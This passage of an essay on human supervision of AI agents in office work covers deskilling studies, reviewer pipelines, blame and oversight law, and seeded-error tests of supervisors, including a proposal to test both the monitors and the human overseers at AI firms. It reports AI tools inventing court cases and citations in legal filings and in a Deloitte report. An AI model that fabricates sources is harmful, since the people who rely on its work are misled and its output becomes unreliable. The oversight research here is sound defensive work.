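The Polish decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have causes other than skill loss. The clinics performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and freed up their capacity. The doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. The decline remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But even with the tool, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before without it, although such tools raised detection by about eight percentage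 points in randomised trials. Chance could explain that gap, but so could something that lowered detection both with and without the tool.

In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either group. They suggest the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days. The Norwegian data also don't rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, so the two studies may not disagree.

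A temporary effect would still be a problem for an office supervisor, who has to judge the agent's work while the agent is in use. But the remedy might be different. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which more training would not necessarily fix.

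Citing Nature, Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, many could not remember how to do certain routine tasks. This is unsurprising after ten years without practice, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at spotting errors.

Concern about skill loss is much more common than direct evidence of it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

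### Skills that people never acquire

An accountant who is out of practice can refresh her skills, but a trainee who has always had an agent may never have learned them. The trainee's manager may not notice, because the trainee's work looks as good as anyone's. The evidence for this problem is stronger than the evidence for skill loss among experienced workers, since it includes randomised trials.

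*The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial involving 487 management consultants. Those who received ChatGPT and some training did better than a control group on three data science tasks outside their expertise. When the researchers tested them without the tool, they found no evidence that the consultants had learned the skills. Nobody had become worse at anything, but Neely points out that companies often take good AI-assisted work as a sign that a junior employee is developing quickly.

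Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial for Anthropic that directly tested the skills needed for supervision. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts.

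The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

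| How the developer used the AI | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegated everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began alone, then relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

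These scores are rough, because about 26 people are spread across six rows. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious. Still, it's encouraging that people apparently learned a lot by letting AI write the code and questioning it afterwards. A trainee accountant might similarly learn from an agent's accounts if she has to find out why each entry is there.

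The trial used a chat assistant and tested people immediately. An agent that does the whole job may leave people less to learn from, and the gap could be larger or smaller after a year of work.

AI help can also make people less willing to persevere. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading, participants working alone did worse and gave up more often than people who had received no help. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions, which suggests that participants lost motivation rather than skill. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that in the first experiment the AI disappeared without warning and pay did not depend on performance, so some participants may have lost interest.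 An employee with a reason to finish might persist for longer.

Some people do seem to learn from working with AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) mentions a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they learned with AI's help.

### Where future reviewers come from

Reviewers usually start out as juniors. A junior clerk processes routine invoices, makes mistakes, is corrected, and eventually corrects other people's mistakes. If an agent processes the routine invoices, the company loses this training without anyone deciding to end it.

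The shortage takes years to appear. Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each stay for ten years, so it needs one new reviewer a year. Juniors take four years to become reviewers and half of them leave before then, so it hires two juniors a year. If it now halves its hiring, nothing changes for four years, because the juniors it already has keep moving up. After that, it gains only one reviewer every two years. Ten years from now it has seven reviewers, and if it then hires more juniors, they will need another four years to qualify. (These figures are invented.)

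Employers may already be hiring fewer young people for such work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

AI may not be the only cause of the gap. Technology firms, which have many of the exposed jobs, such as programming, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. When a firm stops recruiting for any reason, young people are affected most. Some employers may also be holding off on hiring because of what they expect agents to do in future.

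The cause affects how long the gap will last. If interest rates are responsible, hiring may recover, but if agents are, it may fall further. In either case, juniors who are not hired in 2026 will not be experienced reviewers in 2030. Employment figures also do not show how many employed juniors spend their days passing along an agent's work.

A company that trains juniors bears the cost, but its competitors can then hire them. Each company may therefore prefer to recruit reviewers trained elsewhere, which works only while enough companies still train them.

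### Whether supervisors need the old skills

Supervisors may not need every skill people learned in the old job. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, and they expect remembering details, such as the exact form of a command, to matter less as AI tools spread. Similarly, a person who reviews invoices needs to know when a tax rule applies, what a supplier normally charges and which mistakes are expensive, but she doesn't need to type entries quickly.

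Neely argues that generative AI differs from calculators and spreadsheets, which changed the skills people needed without destroying numeracy or financial judgment. Those tools carried out a skill their users already had, he says, while generative AI performs the skill for them. The distinction isn't entirely convincing, because many accountants who understand a spreadsheet have never kept books by hand.

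The main open question is whether people can learn to judge work they have never done. Bainbridge thought this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill helped people fix silent errors, but experience with agents made no detectable difference, so supervising agents may be a poor way to learn. But the developers who questioned the AI's code scored 86% on the quiz without having written it, though there were too few of them to settle the question.

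If agents become reliable enough, the supervisor's judgment may matter less too. The supervisor in the earlier example misses about 520 of the agent's errors a year. An agent that mishandled only 0.01% of the same invoices would make five errors a year. The company would be much safer with that agent and no supervisor, provided the five errors each cost no more than the others.

The remaining errors might well cost more, because they are likely to involve unusual cases. The company would also need people who could confirm that the error rate was 0.01% and notice when a new tax rule had raised it, but that might take only a few experts rather than a whole department.

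### Practice, training and careers

The most obvious way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. A supervisor could process ten invoices a day before looking at the agent's entries, then investigate any disagreements. At six minutes each, the invoices would take an hour, which fits alongside her five hours of review. Some of the ten should be awkward cases, since routine ones would do little to prepare her for the errors that are hardest to recognise.

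The evidence for this remedy is weak. The Polish clinics were in effect running a rotation, using the tool on some days and not on others. After it arrived, their doctors still performed 47% of examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. Regular practice may preserve knowledge but not attention. It's still a sensible precaution for an accountant who would otherwise do no invoices, but an hour a day may not be enough.

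Training on past failures has slightly more direct support. People in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent errors after seeing how their first solutions turned out, though practice alone may explain some of the gain. A finance department could collect examples of its own duplicate payments and wrong bank accounts, mix them with correct invoices, and tell reviewers after each batch which errors they missed and which correct invoices they rejected.

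Bainbridge warns that practice at recognising known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, so she recommends teaching general strategies as well. For invoices, one such strategy might be to trace a payment back to a document that the agent didn't produce. She also thinks it would be a mistake to make a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Companies can plant errors in live work to measure how many a supervisor catches, but they can keep practice cases separate from live work.

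Trainees need AI help that still requires them to work out the answer themselves. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, or with neither. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% below students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did not fall behind. An office could set up its agent so that a trainee has to propose how to book an invoice before she sees the agent's answer.

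Making the AI's answer slightly harder to get may also help. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This is only weak evidence, because the people who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

Finally, a company can make reviewing a career, with trainee posts, an entry test and promotion. The evidence for holding the entry test without AI comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on elite competition rosters. This may be because qualifying for those competitions requires real skill, which filters out people who use AI to avoid practising.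 Such a test can identify people who have learned the work, but the company still has to teach it.

Trainee posts cost money because a supervised agent needs less human time for the same work. In the earlier example, where a missed error adds an hour of work, an invoice takes 2.2 minutes of human time with a supervised agent and 6.6 minutes by hand. Processing 40 invoices a day by hand therefore takes a trainee almost three hours longer than supervising the agent would, and longer still if she makes more mistakes than an experienced clerk. The company used to pay for this practice without noticing, because the invoices needed processing anyway.

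People also have to want to keep the job. Bainbridge thought that watching a machine without having the skill to take over was among the worst kinds of work, because it is boring but carries responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

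## Who is responsible, and what authority the supervisor needs

Companies that put an agent to work usually name a person who is responsible for it. This can plausibly bring the work under control if she can find errors and stop them, because someone who has to answer for the work will make sure it is right. If she can't, naming her mainly decides in advance who will take the blame, though companies tend to assume that naming someone is enough.

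### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall warning then became misleading because it stopped at very steep angles, when the computer treated its readings as invalid, and started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the ocean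 four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The official investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and was replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots could have recovered from the stall, but she objects that American aviation rules still made the pilot in command directly responsible for the whole flight even though automation had taken over much of the control.

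Blaming the operator can also leave a design fault in place. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. A display showed that the wrong station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. But it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

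These are a few famous accidents, so they can't show how often operators take blame they don't deserve. Elish studies how the press and the public assign blame, not how courts do. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer got the blame, partly because the technicians couldn't have known the machine had malfunctioned, and partly because investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public.

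People who supervise agents have a weaker defence than a technician whose screen showed nothing wrong. An agent's trace may run to thousands of words, and after a failure somebody will find the line that the supervisor should have noticed. If the clerk in the invoice example has to release every payment, then by the earlier arithmetic she will approve about 520 wrong payments a year, and the company's records will show her approval of each one.

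### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on algorithms used by governments. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can do the job the rules give them.

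Much of his evidence concerns the ways people use and ignore algorithmic advice:

- Automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.
- Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.
- American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.
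- Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong.

Green also cites a contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he thinks the great majority of the research supports his view.

Green also concludes from this that ineffective oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes a bad tool look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending. The court knew about concerns over the program's accuracy and bias, and it relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the program. Green replies that if the score isn't allowed to change the sentence, there is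 no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

Oversight rules also shift blame to people with less say over the system. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the technology companies blamed the system's users. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had more say than the detective over whether to use it at all.

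Green's evidence is strong for the kind of task he studied, such as a judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where the supervisor can't look up the answer. In much office work the supervisor can. A clerk, for example, can check whether a bank account matches a contract. Oversight should work better where the supervisor has something reliable to check against.

Removing the person would not necessarily make things safer. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its accusations to be wrong when no person took part, and 44% when a person had reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, but if they weren't, review cut the error rate by about half. The remaining rate was still higher than any agency should accept,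 so both Green and his critics can cite this example.

Green would keep human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. Public approval doesn't apply to a private company processing its own invoices, but the company could require the same evidence from whoever proposes the agent. That would put the burden of proof on someone who can still change the plan.

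### What else a person in the process can do

A person who catches few errors may still be worth having in the loop. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop, only some of which concern accuracy. The person may correct the system, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or be accountable for it. The person may also slow the process down, connect the system to its users, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or simply serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this last role.

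The argument from dignity doesn't depend on people being better at the task. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want a person to consider her circumstances and hear her objection, even if software would have reached the same decision. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, presents a related argument that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply, which a machine can't be. This is a serious reason to keep human judges, but it has little bearing on whether a person should approve a routine invoice.

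Defenders of oversight can therefore accept much of Green's evidence and still want people involved. But they have to say which role they want people to play, because a design that works for one role can fail for another. The examples below are illustrative.

| What the person is for | What she needs | How the same design can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors in a shortlist of job applicants | Time with the CVs and the job's requirements | She never speaks to applicants, so she can't hear what the CV left out |
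| Explaining a rejection | The actual grounds for the decision | She can give a kind and convincing explanation of a wrong decision |
| Hearing an appeal | Independence and the power to change the result | If she signed the original decision, she has a reason to defend it |
| Being accountable for the result | Control over how the agent works | She may approve whatever follows the written procedure, since that is easiest to defend |
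| Slowing the agent down | A required pause before it acts | The pause gives her time, but no information about what is wrong |

Explanation is the most troublesome of these. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person could therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it better. Defenders of human involvement can count this as a benefit if the person understands the grounds for the decision and can change the outcome. Green objects to making decisions more acceptable in this way when the person lacks that understanding or power.

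Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system, not just place a human inside it. A company can apply this by writing down the supervisor's purpose before designing her screen. If it wants someone to catch errors and also hear appeals, it may need two people.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring effective oversight. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider (roughly, the builder) and the deployer.

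*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is modest wording given the evidence that knowing about the bias doesn't remove it.

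The European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell employees before using the system at work. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, firms in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversight has time to read the logs.

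These duties cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

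The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to ordinary office agents. Firms previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they must help staff develop that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the Act's high-risk category, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines. In one of the Commission's examples, software ranks job candidates and recruiters are free to override the ranking. The system is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. There is a narrow exception for some listed uses, such as purely preparatory tasks.

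Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties as well as its own. With a general-purpose agent, this can happen by accident. If a firm buys an agent to draft emails, a manager could change its purpose with a single prompt asking it to rank job applicants, without realising that she had changed anything.

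### Meaningful involvement, and where it stops

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators have rejected a literal reading of this rule, which would let a company avoid it by having someone click "approve". Green quotes the UK's data protection authority, which wrote in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

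The UK has since put the idea into law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. The Act permits more such decisions than before, but people can still ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human intervene.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful. What she examined and why she agreed with the algorithm are better evidence than how often she agreed. Green notes that some official guidance treats agreeing too often as a warning sign. But if an agent decides 98 out of 100 loan applications correctly, a perfect reviewer would overrule it twice, and a careless one might also overrule two, picked at random. A regulator who demanded more disagreement would be requiring reviewers to overrule correct decisions.

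In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. The framework is voluntary, but unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, it covers invoice agents as well as recruitment tools.

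Those duties do not apply to many common office agents. The table shows the usual position in the EU, but a particular system's classification depends on its intended purpose and how the company uses it.

| Office agent | High-risk under the AI Act? | Other duties that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers | Usually not | Contract and accounting rules |
| Drafts reports, contracts or a lawyer's court papers | Usually not | Professional duties of whoever signs |
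| Answers customers' general questions | Usually not | Consumer and data protection law |
| Writes internal software | Usually not | Contracts and security rules |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Data protection and discrimination law |
| Assesses consumers' creditworthiness | Yes | Data protection and lending rules |

A company can still be liable for an agent's mistakes when the agent falls outside the AI Act. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. But liability rules don't specify how to prevent mistakes. A company using an invoice agent largely has to decide for itself what the agent's supervisor needs.

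Professional rules assign some of the responsibility. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers who use generative AI must check its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. American securities firms must supervise their business whether or not they use AI.

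British financial regulation is a useful model. It makes named senior managers responsible for areas of a firm's business. Regulators can act against a manager if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This puts responsibility on someone who has the power to hire another reviewer or switch the agent off.

### The lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

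Professionals have been clearly and personally responsible for AI-made errors for several years, so their experience is a fair test of whether responsibility leads to checking. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the law with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing.

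LoDuca was the human in the loop in the strict sense, because the document couldn't go to the court without a lawyer's signature. He had a legal duty to check it, yet he read none of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. When the court asked for copies, LoDuca and Schwartz submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up.

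In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He accepted that lawyers may use AI, and he punished them largely because they had stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. Neither man was a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. LoDuca could have refused to sign, and he could have looked for the cases in any law library and found that they weren't there.

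Responsibility didn't lead to checking in this case, and other lawyers made the same mistake despite the publicity. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court referred him to his regulator. It also concluded that guidance to lawyers was not enough on its own and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, in effect deciding that individual responsibility was insufficient.

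Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who collects court decisions about AI-invented material in filings, found about two a week in spring 2025 and at least two a day by autumn. His collection passed 500 decisions in November. The figures end in 2025, so they can't show whether such filings declined in 2026. They also don't measure how careful lawyers are, because many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, courts were looking harder, and far more people were using AI. If ten times as many filings involved AI and five times as many contained invented cases, the error rate among filings that involved AI would have halved even as the count rose.

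Still, invented citations are easy to expose, and a lawyer who doesn't look them up can face a public reprimand. If personal responsibility doesn't reliably get lawyers to look up citations, it is unlikely to get them to do the slower checks needed to catch silent errors. A firm could instead have someone look up every citation before a filing goes to the partner, so that her signature isn't the only safeguard.

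### Deloitte's refund

The Australian government paid Deloitte, a large firm, about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

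In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work. The firm also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte and the government department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. They may be right, but a reader of the original report could not tell which of its claims rested on real sources.

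Both organisations had reason to check the report. Deloitte's reputation depends on the reliability of its reports, and the department was about to publish this one. Yet nobody who read it at either organisation caught the errors. Rudge found them because he knew the field well enough to doubt that his colleague had written such a book.

The blame at least fell on the firm, which can change how it reviews reports, and not on a junior employee. It is harder to say whether the refund made Deloitte check more carefully. In May 2025, months before the refund, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health staffing plan by Deloitte. Journalists found invented references in it that November, but because the plan came out before the refund, they aren't evidence that the refund failed.

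A client that relies on penalties after the event depends on somebody like Rudge to read the report. It would do better to require a list of sources with working links and check a sample itself before paying the last instalment.

### Dividing the duties

Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight with the people who use agents. Builders should make it easy to trace a result to the steps that produced it, provide controls that users can understand, and show information that suits the task and the user's expertise. Deployers should provide time, training and domain expertise. They should also decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect the trace, escalate a concern or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

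Deployers also need rights against the builder. Passi and Singh recommend that companies make access to incident logs and independent assessment a condition of buying an agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the builder's goodwill. Without those rights, the only detailed record may be of what the supervisor clicked.

How a company divides these duties matters, as the invoice example shows. The agent makes about 1,000 errors a year, and the earlier probabilities give an estimate of what happens to them.

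| What happens to the error | Errors a year | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves no sign on the supervisor's screen | 100 | The builder, and the deployer that set up the display |
| She doesn't look at it | 180 | The deployer, if she lacks time; otherwise the supervisor |
| She looks but doesn't recognise it | 216 | The deployer, through training and access to the contracts |
| She recognises it too late | 25 | The deployer, through a delay before payment |
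| She stops it | 479 | |

If the company holds her responsible for all 521 errors that get through, it is blaming her for at least 100 that she could not have seen. It might be fair to hold her responsible mainly for those she had time to look at but skipped. A replacement would be just as likely to miss most of the others, so dismissing her would change very little.

This division lets the builder blame the settings, the deployer blame the software, and the supervisor blame them both. Each duty therefore needs one owner. For example, the finance director might be responsible for the review time and the payment delay, the IT manager for the agent's permissions, and the clerk for examining the invoices on her list. Many companies have not yet done this. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, cited in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, 74% of companies planned to deploy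 agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

### A test of real authority

Before a company calls someone responsible for an agent, it can use the following questions to check whether she has the authority she needs. The four conditions of oversight described earlier cover what she must be able and want to do, while these questions cover what her employer has to give her. The company should answer them from records, not from her job description.

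The supervisor needs enough time to review the work. If 200 invoices take five hours to review and she has only three, she can properly review 120, and the company should record the other 80 as unreviewed.

The supervisor should be able to open the contract, the purchase order and the history of the supplier's bank details without asking the agent for them. If she has to request access from another department, she will probably ask only when she is already suspicious.

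A supervisor needs the authority to refuse an agent's action. If she holds a payment, it should stay on hold until someone with authority has dealt with her objection. A manager may need the power to overrule her, but he should have to do so under his own name and give a reason. He then becomes responsible for the decision.

*Can the supervisor refuse without being penalized?* Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, argues that nobody will press the red button if they face a penalty for it. The penalty need not be formal. Suppose the clerk holds ten payments a day and two turn out to be wrong. She has prevented two errors but delayed eight correct payments, and those suppliers may complain. If her employer judges her by invoices paid on time, as in the earlier example, all ten count against her.

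A supervisor who can refuse freely may refuse too often, so the company can ask her for a short reason each time and look for patterns. But it should judge a refusal by what she could see at the time, not by whether the invoice turned out to be correct. A new bank account on an urgent invoice is a good reason to stop a payment, even when the supplier really has changed banks.

The records may show that the supervisor has never refused anything, or that her manager releases every payment she holds. In that case the manager is making the decisions, and the company should put his name on the payments.

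## Testing whether the supervisor catches errors

A company can give its supervisor time, training and authority and still not know how many errors she catches. A lack of visible problems doesn't show that supervision works, though many companies assume it does. An agent's duplicate payments, for example, can stay hidden for months, whether she misses one error in ten or nine in ten. The assumption matters because many systems depend on human evaluation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on it.

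### What approval rates leave out

Suppose a supervisor approves 97% of what the agent sends her. The other 3% depends on three things:

rejection rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the agent's error rate, d is her catch rate (the share of errors she detects) and f is her false alarm rate (the share of correct items she rejects). Nobody can work out three unknown numbers from one known number. In this invented example, two very different reviewers each reject 30 of 1,000 invoices:

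| Reviewer | Wrong invoices | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, with a bad agent | 300 | 9 | 21 | 291 |

Override counts have the same problem, but they are more useful once the company knows the agent's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, proposes comparing the two. If an operator never overrides a machine that is known to make errors, she isn't reviewing its work. The comparison can expose a reviewer who does nothing, but not one who overrides the right number of cases at random.

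Reviewers' confidence is also a weak guide to whether they caught the errors, because people are often sure of work in which they have missed one. Dissanayake and colleagues learned more by asking people how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants each fixed one silent error and missed another, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the error. But the ratings did not reliably show which participants were more thorough. A manager could therefore ask a reviewer which of today's batches she checked least carefully, but shouldn't use such ratings to rank staff.

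Keystroke counts can also be misleading, because they would have recorded some of the best reviewing as idle time. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent error, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it.

### How to run a seeded-error test

A more direct method is to put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and count how many the supervisor catches. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose this for firms that build AI models in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They say that outsiders have tested those firms' automated monitors with seeded errors, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people behind the monitors. They work at Apollo Research, which carried out some of the monitor tests.

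For the invoice agent, the test could have five steps:

1. *Choose realistic errors.* The finance department uses mistakes the agent has really made, such as duplicate invoices and outdated bank accounts, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.
2. *Change one thing at a time.* *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI models' scientific judgment, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing a single error. Here, that could mean taking a correct entry and changing only the account number.
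3. *Place the errors without warning.* The supervisor should know that the company runs such tests, but not when.
4. *Keep them from taking effect.* A colleague keeps a list of the seeded invoices, and the payment system refuses to pay anything on it, even if the supervisor approves it.
5. *Record the results.* The company counts the errors she catches and the correct invoices she rejects, and notes how long she spends on each.

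The choice of errors can greatly change the result. *EverydayBench* (2026) used seeded errors to test automated judges of digital office work. The simplest judge caught 97.4% of the citations swapped for ones from another site, but only 74.2% of the altered values. A company that seeds mostly easy errors will get a score that overstates how well its supervisors catch errors.

Seeded errors also need to enter the process before the software builds the supervisor's display. In the earlier example, 10% of the agent's errors leave no sign on her screen. If the company seeds only errors that she could see, it should expect her to stop about 53% of them, although she stops only 48% of the real ones.

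The benchmark also shows why a test needs items without errors. Its most elaborate judge caught 428 of 472 seeded errors (90.7%), about ten percentage points more than the simplest one, but it also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered items (11.7%). The researchers did not measure false alarms for the simpler judges, so the elaborate one may have been better at distinguishing errors from correct work, or it may just have flagged more items of both kinds.

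### What 30 catches out of 60 prove

Suppose the company seeds two errors a day for 30 working days, and the supervisor catches 30 of the 60. Her catch rate in the test is 50%, but luck could have pushed it up or down. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.5, n is 60 and z is 1.96. It runs from 38% to 62%. The agent makes about 1,000 errors a year, so she probably misses between 380 and 620 of them, provided the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

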